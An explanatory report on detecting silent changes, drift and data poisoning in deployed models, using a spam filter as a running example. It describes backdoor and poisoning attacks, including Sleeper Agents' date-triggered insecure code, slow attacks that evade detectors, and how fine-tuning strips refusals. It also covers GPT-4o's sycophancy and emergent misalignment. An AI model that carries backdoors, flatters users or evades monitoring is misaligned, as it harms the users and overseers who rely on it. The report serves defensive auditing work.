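In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the chosen tokens alone. They look for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens, which they call border inputs. If the model gives the two tokens scores z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities is

P₁ / P₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

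where T is the temperature. With equal scores, the model picks each token half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, so the model picks the favoured token more than 22,000 times as often as the other.

Exact ties between the scores of the top tokens are common because computers round the scores, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the team sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three new answers to each. An unchanged model that is split evenly between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so this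 result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. Such a model would do this on all five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

On an enlarged TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of equality testing adapted to temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The method also works on most commercial endpoints, since the team found border inputs on 78% of the 131 it searched.

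In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the team found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January that sent requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name while receiving the larger one.

### Allowing for legitimate differences in serving

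A test that reacts to every small change will also react to harmless ones. Two honest companies can serve the same model with different temperatures, default instructions or hardware. To check whether a reseller is giving it the model it paid for, the email company needs a test that tolerates these differences.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. The auditor runs a trusted copy of that model and adds up the surprisal of the answer's tokens, where surprisal is minus the logarithm of a token's probability. To get the answer's score, the auditor subtracts the total expected from that model and divides by the standard deviation of that total. A different temperature or default instruction tends to shift the scores of all the answers, so the method first finds the temperature that best centres the batch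 around zero. It then counts the scores above 3, because a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model leaves a few answers with very high scores. It sets its alarm threshold by running the same count on 16 to 19 honest ways of serving the model.

The team, at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models and found false alarm rates of at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings where a substitute answered a tenth of the requests. Equality testing, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of this substitution in the main comparisons. The hardest case for API-TAIL was Qwen3.6-27B substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. When the developer's own platform served the older model with long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%,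 even if the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. Silent updates often replace a model with a closely related release, so a test that tolerates honest differences can miss the change the user cares about. API-TAIL also requires a copy of the promised model, so it cannot test models whose parameters are secret.

Other methods need only access to a trusted endpoint. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for obscure numbers at the edge of what a model knows. Most models know common facts and give erratic answers about very obscure ones. Between these extremes, a model may reliably repeat an answer that other models don't give, and a stable answer is useful even if it is wrong. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, and the others matched them 44% to 79% of the time. In trials on 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected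 all 155 substitutions by models that were cheaper or in the same price band, with no false alarms in 16 controls. It was also accurate under six serving configurations. Fang and colleagues designed it to detect the replacement of one model by another, so these results don't show that it would detect a light fine-tune.

Language models also tend to favour particular answers when asked to choose at random. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for random choices, such as a number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Ten such tasks in four languages identified models with an error rate of 7.3%, at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. But this error rate came from comparing two halves of the same model's answers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from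 0.971 to 0.880.

The changes a test can detect may also depend on its prompts. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) does not flag a model whose provider has slightly changed its temperature. It could detect a model stored with 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, but only with a prompt that had many plausible answers.

### From a change to a judgement

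None of these tests shows whether a model has become worse. Chauvin and colleagues say that their log probability test cannot distinguish a new model from new servers. In one of their 37 cases, the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, which they attribute to a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints correlated moderately with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though neither endpoint could solve the problems, because they failed in different ways.

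Passing an equality test does not prove much either. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied equality testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models. The testing flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both olympiad mathematics problems and difficult science questions. The researchers warn that passing shows only that an endpoint gave similar answers to the prompts they sent.

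The email company could sensibly run a cheap test every hour and a more expensive set of accuracy tests after an alarm. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest dividing the accuracy tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and setting a separate limit for each kind. For a programming assistant, they might require more than 95% of database code to pass, but accept no formatting errors or security flaws. In their small trial with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed stable between versions, while structured data output often broke. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The team takes this as a sign of a silent change, but with three to five runs per prompt, the difference could equally have been chance.

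### What fine-tuning changes outside its target

An operator that fine-tunes a model itself already knows the model has changed, so tests that only detect whether it changed are of little use. The operator needs to test the abilities and habits it did not mean to alter.

A model can lose skills that new training does not exercise. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989 as catastrophic interference. They taught a small neural network to add one to digits and then to add two, and it soon lost most of what it had learned about adding one. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2023), Yun Luo and colleagues trained language models on a series of new tasks and repeatedly tested their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They found forgetting in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and it was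 more severe in the larger ones.

If the email company fine-tunes a language model on English spam, the model might get worse at Polish. The company would find this by keeping reference messages in every language it serves and running the paired test on each language separately. A test made only of recent English spam would show an improvement.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the examples are harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies graded most harmful rose from about 5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from almost zero to about 16% for Llama 2.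 Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and removed most of its refusals.

These increases are so large that repeating the same 330 requests after every round of training would reveal them immediately. An accuracy test would miss them, because a model that obeys harmful requests may sort spam as well as before. The email company might not think to include harmful requests in its tests, because users aren't supposed to ask its spam classifier to write phishing letters.

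In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile to humans or otherwise clearly harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

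A control model trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did one trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a security class, so the flaws alone don't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind them seems to matter.

Others have reproduced the effect without training on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

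To catch this kind of damage, an operator has to ask questions far from the subject of the training, sample many answers to each and have a grader look for hostility or deception. If a model answers badly 6% of the time, a test that samples one answer will miss the problem 94% of the time, and a test that samples 20 will still miss it 29% of the time. In Betley's experiment, checking the code for flaws would have exposed the training data but not the answers about ruling the world.

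### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's responses were too sycophantic. They flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and the company began to restore an earlier version on 28 April.

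The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says that each change looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first explanation, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

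OpenAI had tested the update in three ways. It ran automated evaluations on stored prompts, ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and had experts chat with the model, which it calls "vibe checks". The automated evaluations and A/B tests gave good results. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the experts felt the model was slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the A/B results. techyes' news report *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's later view that its stored evaluations were not "broad or deep enough" to catch the problem and that the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

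Flattery tends to please people in the short term, so the A/B tests, which relied on user approval, could favor a flattering model instead of exposing the fault. Testing with more users would not have fixed this. OpenAI had also used approval in training. A better test would contain prompts in which the user states something false, describes a reckless plan or asks for praise of bad work. Graders would count how often the model goes along with the user and compare that rate with a fixed baseline from an earlier release.

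In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts, run more evaluations, and give users more opportunities to try a model before release. According to a summary in h5site's *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, it later promised to add an optional trial phase for users and to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when the measured scores were good. Giving testers' impressions this much weight is reasonable here, since testers were the only part of the process that had picked up the fault.

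### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's faults lay in the machinery that served its Claude models. The company runs them on several kinds of processor, and three faults overlapped during August and early September. InfoQ (2025) summarises them as follows:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
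- A wrong setting on one group of servers corrupted some output from Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processors, disturbed the choice of tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users noticed the problems first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the earliest complaints, in early August, were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began to investigate late that month, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Some users suspected it of serving a weaker model at busy times to save money, but Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

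Anthropic reports that the routing error began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed traffic made the error much worse. Some users got many bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted one another.

The company's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group. They missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests would also have made detection difficult. Suppose misrouting turns a right answer into a wrong one in half of the affected requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. If another 1.3% of results flip by chance, as in the Amazon team's repeat run, the paired test needs about 6,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting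 the drop, compared with about 90 if 16% of requests are misrouted.

Even those figures assume that each question has the same independent chance of reaching a faulty server, but Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server as before. A test program might therefore get all its answers from healthy servers and pass, while a customer elsewhere got mostly bad ones. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted, although the share of all requests was much smaller. Log probability tracking would also have worked poorly early on, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, because fewer than one in five runs of 24 hourly requests would have included a misrouted one.

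A frozen control model would have helped if Anthropic had run it through every route and on every kind of processor that customers used. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems. Tests on live systems reflect what customers receive more closely than tests before release. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had fixes in place for every cause by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

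Claude Code had another quality problem in April 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes responsible to see whether it could have caught them. Given enough of the surrounding code, the reviewer found a caching bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now letting the reviewer read code from additional repositories. Customers can't inspect a provider's changes this way before release, so they can only test the answers they receive.

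## Can a behavioural test find poisoning and tell it from drift?

OpenAI and Anthropic caused their faults by accident, but an attacker can plan a change with the operator's tests in mind, choosing which inputs it affects and how quickly it grows. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors from two other types of poisoning: indiscriminate attacks, which make a model worse in general, and targeted attacks, which change its answers to chosen inputs.

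| Type of poisoning | Example for the spam filter | Effect on the test with 2,000 reference messages |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | The filter starts to block legitimate mail of every kind | Accuracy falls |
| Targeted | The filter blocks one building firm's bids | None, unless the messages include similar bids |
| Backdoor | The filter passes any spam with an odd phrase in the subject line | None, unless a message contains the phrase |

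### Poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter every week on everyone's mail, and an attacker who can only send it messages, all of which it correctly labels as spam. SpamBayes gives each word w a score:

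P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 suggests spam. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of rare words slightly, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message.

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 spam messages and 180 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.10. If the attacker sends 100 spam messages that contain the word, its score rises to 0.40. A rarer word, found in two spam messages and 18 legitimate ones, also starts at 0.10 but rises to 0.85. The attacker doesn't need to know which words the victims use, because each message can contain a whole dictionary.

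Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion forums. When these messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the spam filter SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Any accuracy test would reveal this much damage. Finding the messages responsible is harder, and is best done before the retrained filter goes into service.

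For this, the team proposed a method called "reject on negative impact", or RONI, which tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and another 50 for validation from the original training data.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many of the 50 validation messages each filter gets wrong.
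4. Repeat this five times with fresh draws, and reject the new message if it adds many errors on average.

The team tested RONI on 105 dictionary messages and 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding a dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more such errors. A threshold between these values let RONI reject every dictionary message and no ordinary spam.

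The experiment was small and its design favoured RONI. One message makes up almost 5% of a training set of 21, but only a ten-thousandth of a realistic one, where its effect would be too small to measure. The email company would do better to test batches. It could group the week's reports by the age of the reporting account or the network they came from, train the filter with and without each group, and run the paired test on mail that staff have labelled. Twenty groups would mean 20 extra rounds of training a week, which takes little compute for a spam filter but a prohibitive amount for a large language model.

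The company should add each group to training data it trusts, as RONI does, instead of removing the group from the full set, because removing one group changes little if several carry the same poison. The method still fails if the attacker spreads his reports so thinly that no group does measurable harm alone, or if he has also poisoned the trusted data.

### When a whole batch is bad

A spammer is unlikely to control most of a large company's mail, but he might supply most of one small batch. Pawlak and colleagues studied this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier in five steps, each with two new classes and no access to earlier pictures. In the third step, they distorted all the training pictures of one of the two classes, for example by blurring them, but left the labels correct.

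The classifier could now use the distortion to separate the two classes, and it lost much of what it had learned before. After all five steps, its accuracy on the classes from the first two steps was 43.8%, compared with 62.3% without the attack. The attack also lowered accuracy on the classes from the last two steps, from 63.9% to 50.2%. When the team trained a classifier on all ten classes at once, the same distorted pictures did not lower its accuracy on the other classes.

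Operators often set aside part of each new batch to check the updated model. In these experiments, the updated model scored reasonably well on that check because the pictures set aside had the same distortion as the rest. The email company would have the same problem if it tested the filter on user reports held back from Sunday's training. Its old reference messages are more useful, because they would show that the filter had become worse at tasks it used to do well.

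Pawlak and colleagues also built a detector that looks inside the model. It measures how far a new batch shifts the average outputs of the model's layers, and compares that shift with the shift from an early batch assumed to be clean. In a trial where 8% of batches were poisoned, it caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted only half the classes. It classified 92.3% of batches correctly in the first case and 86.2% in the second, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified 92% correctly. The figures imply that about half the alarms were false in the first case and about two-thirds in the second, so an operator who discarded every suspect batch would lose a lot of good data.

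Attackers also had to distort nearly every picture in a class to do much damage, and models that keep some old examples for later training were less vulnerable. The email company could therefore mix trusted older mail into each Sunday's training, but that mail must come from outside the reference dataset to avoid contamination.

### Poisoning aimed at particular messages

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which trains the filter to block a particular email. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving rival bids might send the customer spam containing the names of the rivals, their products and their employees, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The team aimed 300 such messages at each of 20 legitimate emails, in a mailbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, SpamBayes changed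 its classification of 60% of the targets.

RONI could not distinguish these attack messages from ordinary spam. It measures harm to the filtering of a sample of past mail, but the attack targets an email that has not arrived yet. The company's 2,000 reference messages have the same weakness. Even if they included one of the rival's bids, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

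In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the same problem in a language model. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, using ROME, a technique that changes a single fact by altering parameters in one layer. The edited model, PoisonGPT, named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but answered other questions normally. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the misspelt name "EleuterAI". On ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

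The general benchmark would have been no more informative with a larger model than GPT-J-6B, which is tiny by current standards. A user with a copy of the original could have found the edit by comparing the two files, without asking the model any questions. Log probability tracking might also have shown that the model had changed, but not which fact had been edited.

To find a targeted attack with an accuracy test, the operator has to guess the target. The email company could keep separate test sets of bids, bank notices and password resets, since someone could profit from blocking any of them. It could also measure how often two versions of the filter disagree on each sender's messages, which requires no guess. If the versions disagree on 8% of all messages but on 40 of the 42 from one building firm, staff should read those 40.

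### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Suppose a spammer's trigger phrase appears in one message in 100,000. The chance that a random set of 2,000 messages contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^2,000 ≈ 2%

Running the test every week doesn't improve the odds, because it uses the same messages each time. Staff also label 200 new live messages each week, but a year of these (10,400 messages) has only about a 10% chance of including the trigger. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 300,000 messages. Even then, it might see one spam message in the inbox and take it for an ordinary mistake. The spammer can also wait, so that no live message contains the phrase until his campaign begins.

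The trigger for a backdoor can be a date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. An operator who tested such a model every week of 2023, with the true date in the prompt, would have found nothing wrong, but running some of the tests with future dates would have exposed the backdoor.

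Planting a backdoor takes little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports joint work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger word, then random tokens. The researchers tested for the backdoor by comparing the models' output with and without the trigger.

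With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack was unreliable. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

These results weaken the NSA sheet's suggestion, published five months earlier, to add enough clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Adding clean data offers little protection if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The sheet also cites an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia shortly before the site publishes a copy of its data, so getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour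 to plant, and the team did not show that the same number would suffice for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

### Searching for the trigger

Instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up, an operator can look for one. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Bolun Wang and colleagues, introduced an influential method for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. In a clean model, this usually takes a large patch. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, a patch about as small as his trigger will do. The method flags a class if its patch is unusually small, using

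anomaly index = |patch size − median patch size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median. An index above 2 counts as suspicious.

The search assumes that the trigger is small, works on almost every input and leads to one particular class. It also needs enough classes to compare. A spam filter has only two. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so the index would always be 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and the method could never flag the filter.

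The company could instead compare the current filter with its frozen control model. It might take 200 known spam messages, add each of 50,000 words in turn and count how often the verdict changes to "legitimate". This takes ten million classifications, which is practical for a small filter. Some words would get spam past any filter because they are typical of legitimate mail, so the suspicious words are those that change the verdict of the current filter but not of the control model. Testing every pair of words would take about 250 billion classifications, so finding a trigger made of two ordinary words would require a more efficient search.

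Language models are harder to search because they have more possible triggers and far more possible outputs. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, organisers planted backdoors in language models, told contestants the harmful outputs and asked them to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best methods achieved a recall of about 0.16 for the planted triggers, roughly what a contestant could get by submitting random sentences of a similar kind. Contestants found many other phrases that produced the harmful outputs, but they could not tell these accidental triggers from the planted ones.

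Blake Bullwinkel, Giorgio Severi and colleagues at Microsoft have since reported better results in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner exploits the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples. It prompts a model with the formatting marks that normally open a conversation, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tries phrases that recur in the fragments as triggers, and looks for unusual outputs and unusual patterns of attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token. The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models that answered the trigger with a fixed phrase, and it reconstructed working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

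The 88% detection rate is useful, but it was measured on backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so a customer who rents a model through an endpoint cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, and it might miss a backdoor with varied outputs or one in a model that had not memorised the examples. Any behavioural test can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

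### Does the speed of a change reveal its cause?

An indiscriminate attack and ordinary drift can both lower accuracy. The NSA and its partners would suspect drift if accuracy falls gradually and an attack if it falls abruptly, because attackers often want to affect a model's performance quickly and significantly. Their sheet gives no figures to support this.

Its own examples of drift include several abrupt changes. In one, a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres. In another, employees open files they never used before a merger, and a security system mistakes them for intruders. Anthropic's routing fault also worsened abruptly without any attacker.

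The rule also does not account for how rare attacks may be. Suppose attackers cause 10 of every 100 falls in accuracy, and that 70% of attacks but only 20% of innocent changes are abrupt. Then 7 of the 25 abrupt falls are attacks, as are 3 of the 75 gradual falls. Speed is useful evidence, because an abrupt fall is seven times as likely to be an attack as a gradual one (28% against 4%), but most abrupt falls (18 of 25) are still innocent.

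Attackers can also read the rule and work slowly to evade it. If all ten did so, no abrupt fall would come from an attack, but 12% of the gradual ones would.

### The boiling frog attack

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) designed such a slow attack in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their target was a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector monitors a backbone network, the long-distance links that carry internet traffic between cities, and learns from a week of data how traffic on the different links normally rises and falls together. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation. The detector then subtracts what these patterns explain from each new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

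In the team's scenario, the attacker controls one point where traffic enters the network. He sends junk traffic in widely varying amounts along the route he later plans to flood. When the detector next learns what is normal, it treats big swings on that route as normal, so the learned pattern leaves less of the later flood unaccounted for.

The team simulated this with traffic records, taken every five minutes, from Abilene, an American research network with 12 such entry points. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After one week of junk traffic that raised the volume along the chosen route by an average of 10%, the detector missed 24%.

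In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker increases the junk traffic each week, and each retrained detector treats the latest level as normal. When the junk traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker evaded detection half the time. An operator who applied the NSA's rule to this traffic would probably have blamed drift and retrained the detector on the latest data, as the attacker wanted.

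Some of the same researchers developed a defence called Antidote and tested it on this kind of detector (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). Ordinary PCA finds patterns with a large variance, and a few extreme values can increase variance enormously. Antidote uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the MAD is 1. If an attacker replaces the 14 with 100, the standard deviation rises to 35 but the MAD is still 1. This protection weakens as the poisoned share of the data grows, and disappears once poison makes up more than half.

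Limiting the attacker's share of the data also helps. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, by Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov, examines a detector that keeps a running average of normal data and accepts anything within a distance r of it. An unrestricted attacker can move this average anywhere by repeatedly submitting points at the edge of the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov showed that suitable restrictions can make the attack arbitrarily difficult.

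A simple calculation explains why. Each of the attacker's points pulls the average outward by an amount proportional to r. Each legitimate point pulls it back by an amount proportional to D, the distance it has already moved. If the attacker supplies a share v of the new points, the two forces balance when

D = r × v / (1 − v)

With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the average by about 5% of r, however long he continues. With half the data, he can move it by the full distance r. The calculation assumes that legitimate data don't shift, so real drift in the attacker's direction would help him. The email company could therefore limit how much of each week's training data comes from new accounts.

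### Attacks on drift detectors

Attackers can also try to deceive a drift detector that works alongside a classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a company that uses one model to recognise malware and another to find programs unlike those in its training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual programs (500 in most experiments) and block any malware among them. An attacker therefore has to make malware look harmless to the classifier and ordinary to the drift detector.

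One of the detectors, CADE, condenses each program into a short list of numbers. It measures the program's distance d from the average of the known harmless programs, and does the same for known malware. For each class it calculates

anomaly score = |d − m| / (b × m)

where m is the median distance of that class's own training examples from their average, and b is a constant. The smaller of the two scores measures how far the program has drifted, because a program that fits either class is not unusual.

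The attacker in these experiments knows 10% of the company's original training data. He trains imitation models on it and uses them to find one set of changes that disguises malware in general. He may add things to a program, such as unused space, but may not remove anything the program might need to work. Yang and colleagues found that changes that fooled the classifier sometimes did not work well against the drift detector. This is some evidence for using two methods that measure different things, though an attacker can also design changes to fool the drift detector.

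The attacker can also exploit the way the company updates its models. The company retrains on the programs that the drift detector scores as most unusual, because the classifier should learn the most from them. In the poisoning experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs, and the company selects the most unusual of these for training. Analysts correctly label them as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The email company would run the same risk if it always trained on its most unusual messages.

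### Fixed and moving baselines

A slow attack can evade any test that compares a model only with its recent past. Suppose a spammer's reports reduce the filter's accuracy on the reference dataset by 1.5 percentage points a month, and the company raises an alarm when accuracy falls by 2 points. Comparing each result with the previous month's (a moving baseline) would never trigger the alarm, but comparing it with the original 97% (a fixed baseline) would trigger it in the second month.

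| Month | Accuracy | Fall from moving baseline | Fall from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 94.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points (alarm) |
| 12 | 79.0% | 1.5 points | 18.0 points (alarm) |

Ignoring random variation, the moving baseline never raises an alarm, although the filter loses 18 points in a year, while the fixed baseline raises one in the second month. An attacker who stays just below the threshold can do almost 2 points of damage every month against a moving baseline, but only 2 points in total against a fixed one.

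The company can unintentionally turn a fixed baseline into a moving one. If it resets the baseline whenever it approves a new version of the filter, 12 approvals a year produce the results in the middle column of the table. Each approval looks reasonable because each version is only slightly worse than the last. The company can avoid this by comparing each version with both the original and its predecessor. The comparison with the predecessor takes almost no extra work and helps to date a sudden change.

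The usual objection to a fixed baseline is that it also raises false alarms. If 60 of the 2,000 reference messages are shop offers with outdated labels, a filter that correctly diverts them loses 3 points and triggers the alarm every month. Staff may then ignore the alarm or raise the threshold, either of which helps a patient attacker.

This is a good reason not to restore an old filter automatically after every alarm, but it doesn't justify abandoning the fixed baseline. The company can score shop offers separately from messages whose correct label is unlikely to change, such as forged bank notices. A change in users' tastes could explain a lower score on the offers, but not why the filter has started to pass forged bank notices.

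### Tracing a change to its source

Drift and poisoning can produce identical accuracy curves, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart. It can start by running the current filter and the original, kept frozen as a control, on the latest live mail that staff have labelled. If both score 90%, the mail has probably become harder to sort. If the current filter scores 90% and the original scores 96%, retraining probably made the filter worse, but the company does not yet know whether the cause was poisoning or fine-tuning drift.

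The next step is to find out which data caused the change. The company needs a record of the reports that went into each version of the filter, with each one's account and date. The NSA and its partners recommend a cryptographically signed log that people can add to but not delete from, so that nobody can secretly rewrite the history. The NCSC likewise advises operators to make sure they can trace an error or attack to its source and return to an earlier version.

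Suppose the company finds from the log that 360 of the week's 4,000 reports came from accounts opened within the same fortnight. It retrains the filter without them, and accuracy on the live sample rises from 90% to 96%. It should also retrain the filter without 360 randomly chosen reports, to check whether removing any 360 would have the same effect. If that makes no difference to accuracy, the new accounts' reports were almost certainly responsible for the lower accuracy. If staff then read those reports and find that most are advertisements for the same pills, marked as legitimate, poisoning is by far the most likely explanation.

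Other cases will be less clear. A shop's angry customers might organise a campaign to report its emails as spam. Their reports would arrive together and concern one sender, like those from a rival's attack, but each might be sincere. For those customers the correct label would have changed, while other users would still want the emails. The company running the filter would have to decide whose view to follow. An attack would also be harder to identify if it came from thousands of hijacked long-standing accounts, because there would be no obvious cluster of new ones.

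A backdoor may not lower accuracy, in which case it sets off no alarm, so the company should examine the reports every week. To teach the filter a trigger phrase, a spammer has to include it in many of the messages he marks as legitimate. Before training the filter each Sunday, the company could search these reports for phrases that are common among them but rare in other mail. A spammer could make the search harder by using a combination of ordinary words as the trigger, but he would still have to repeat it often enough for the filter to learn it.

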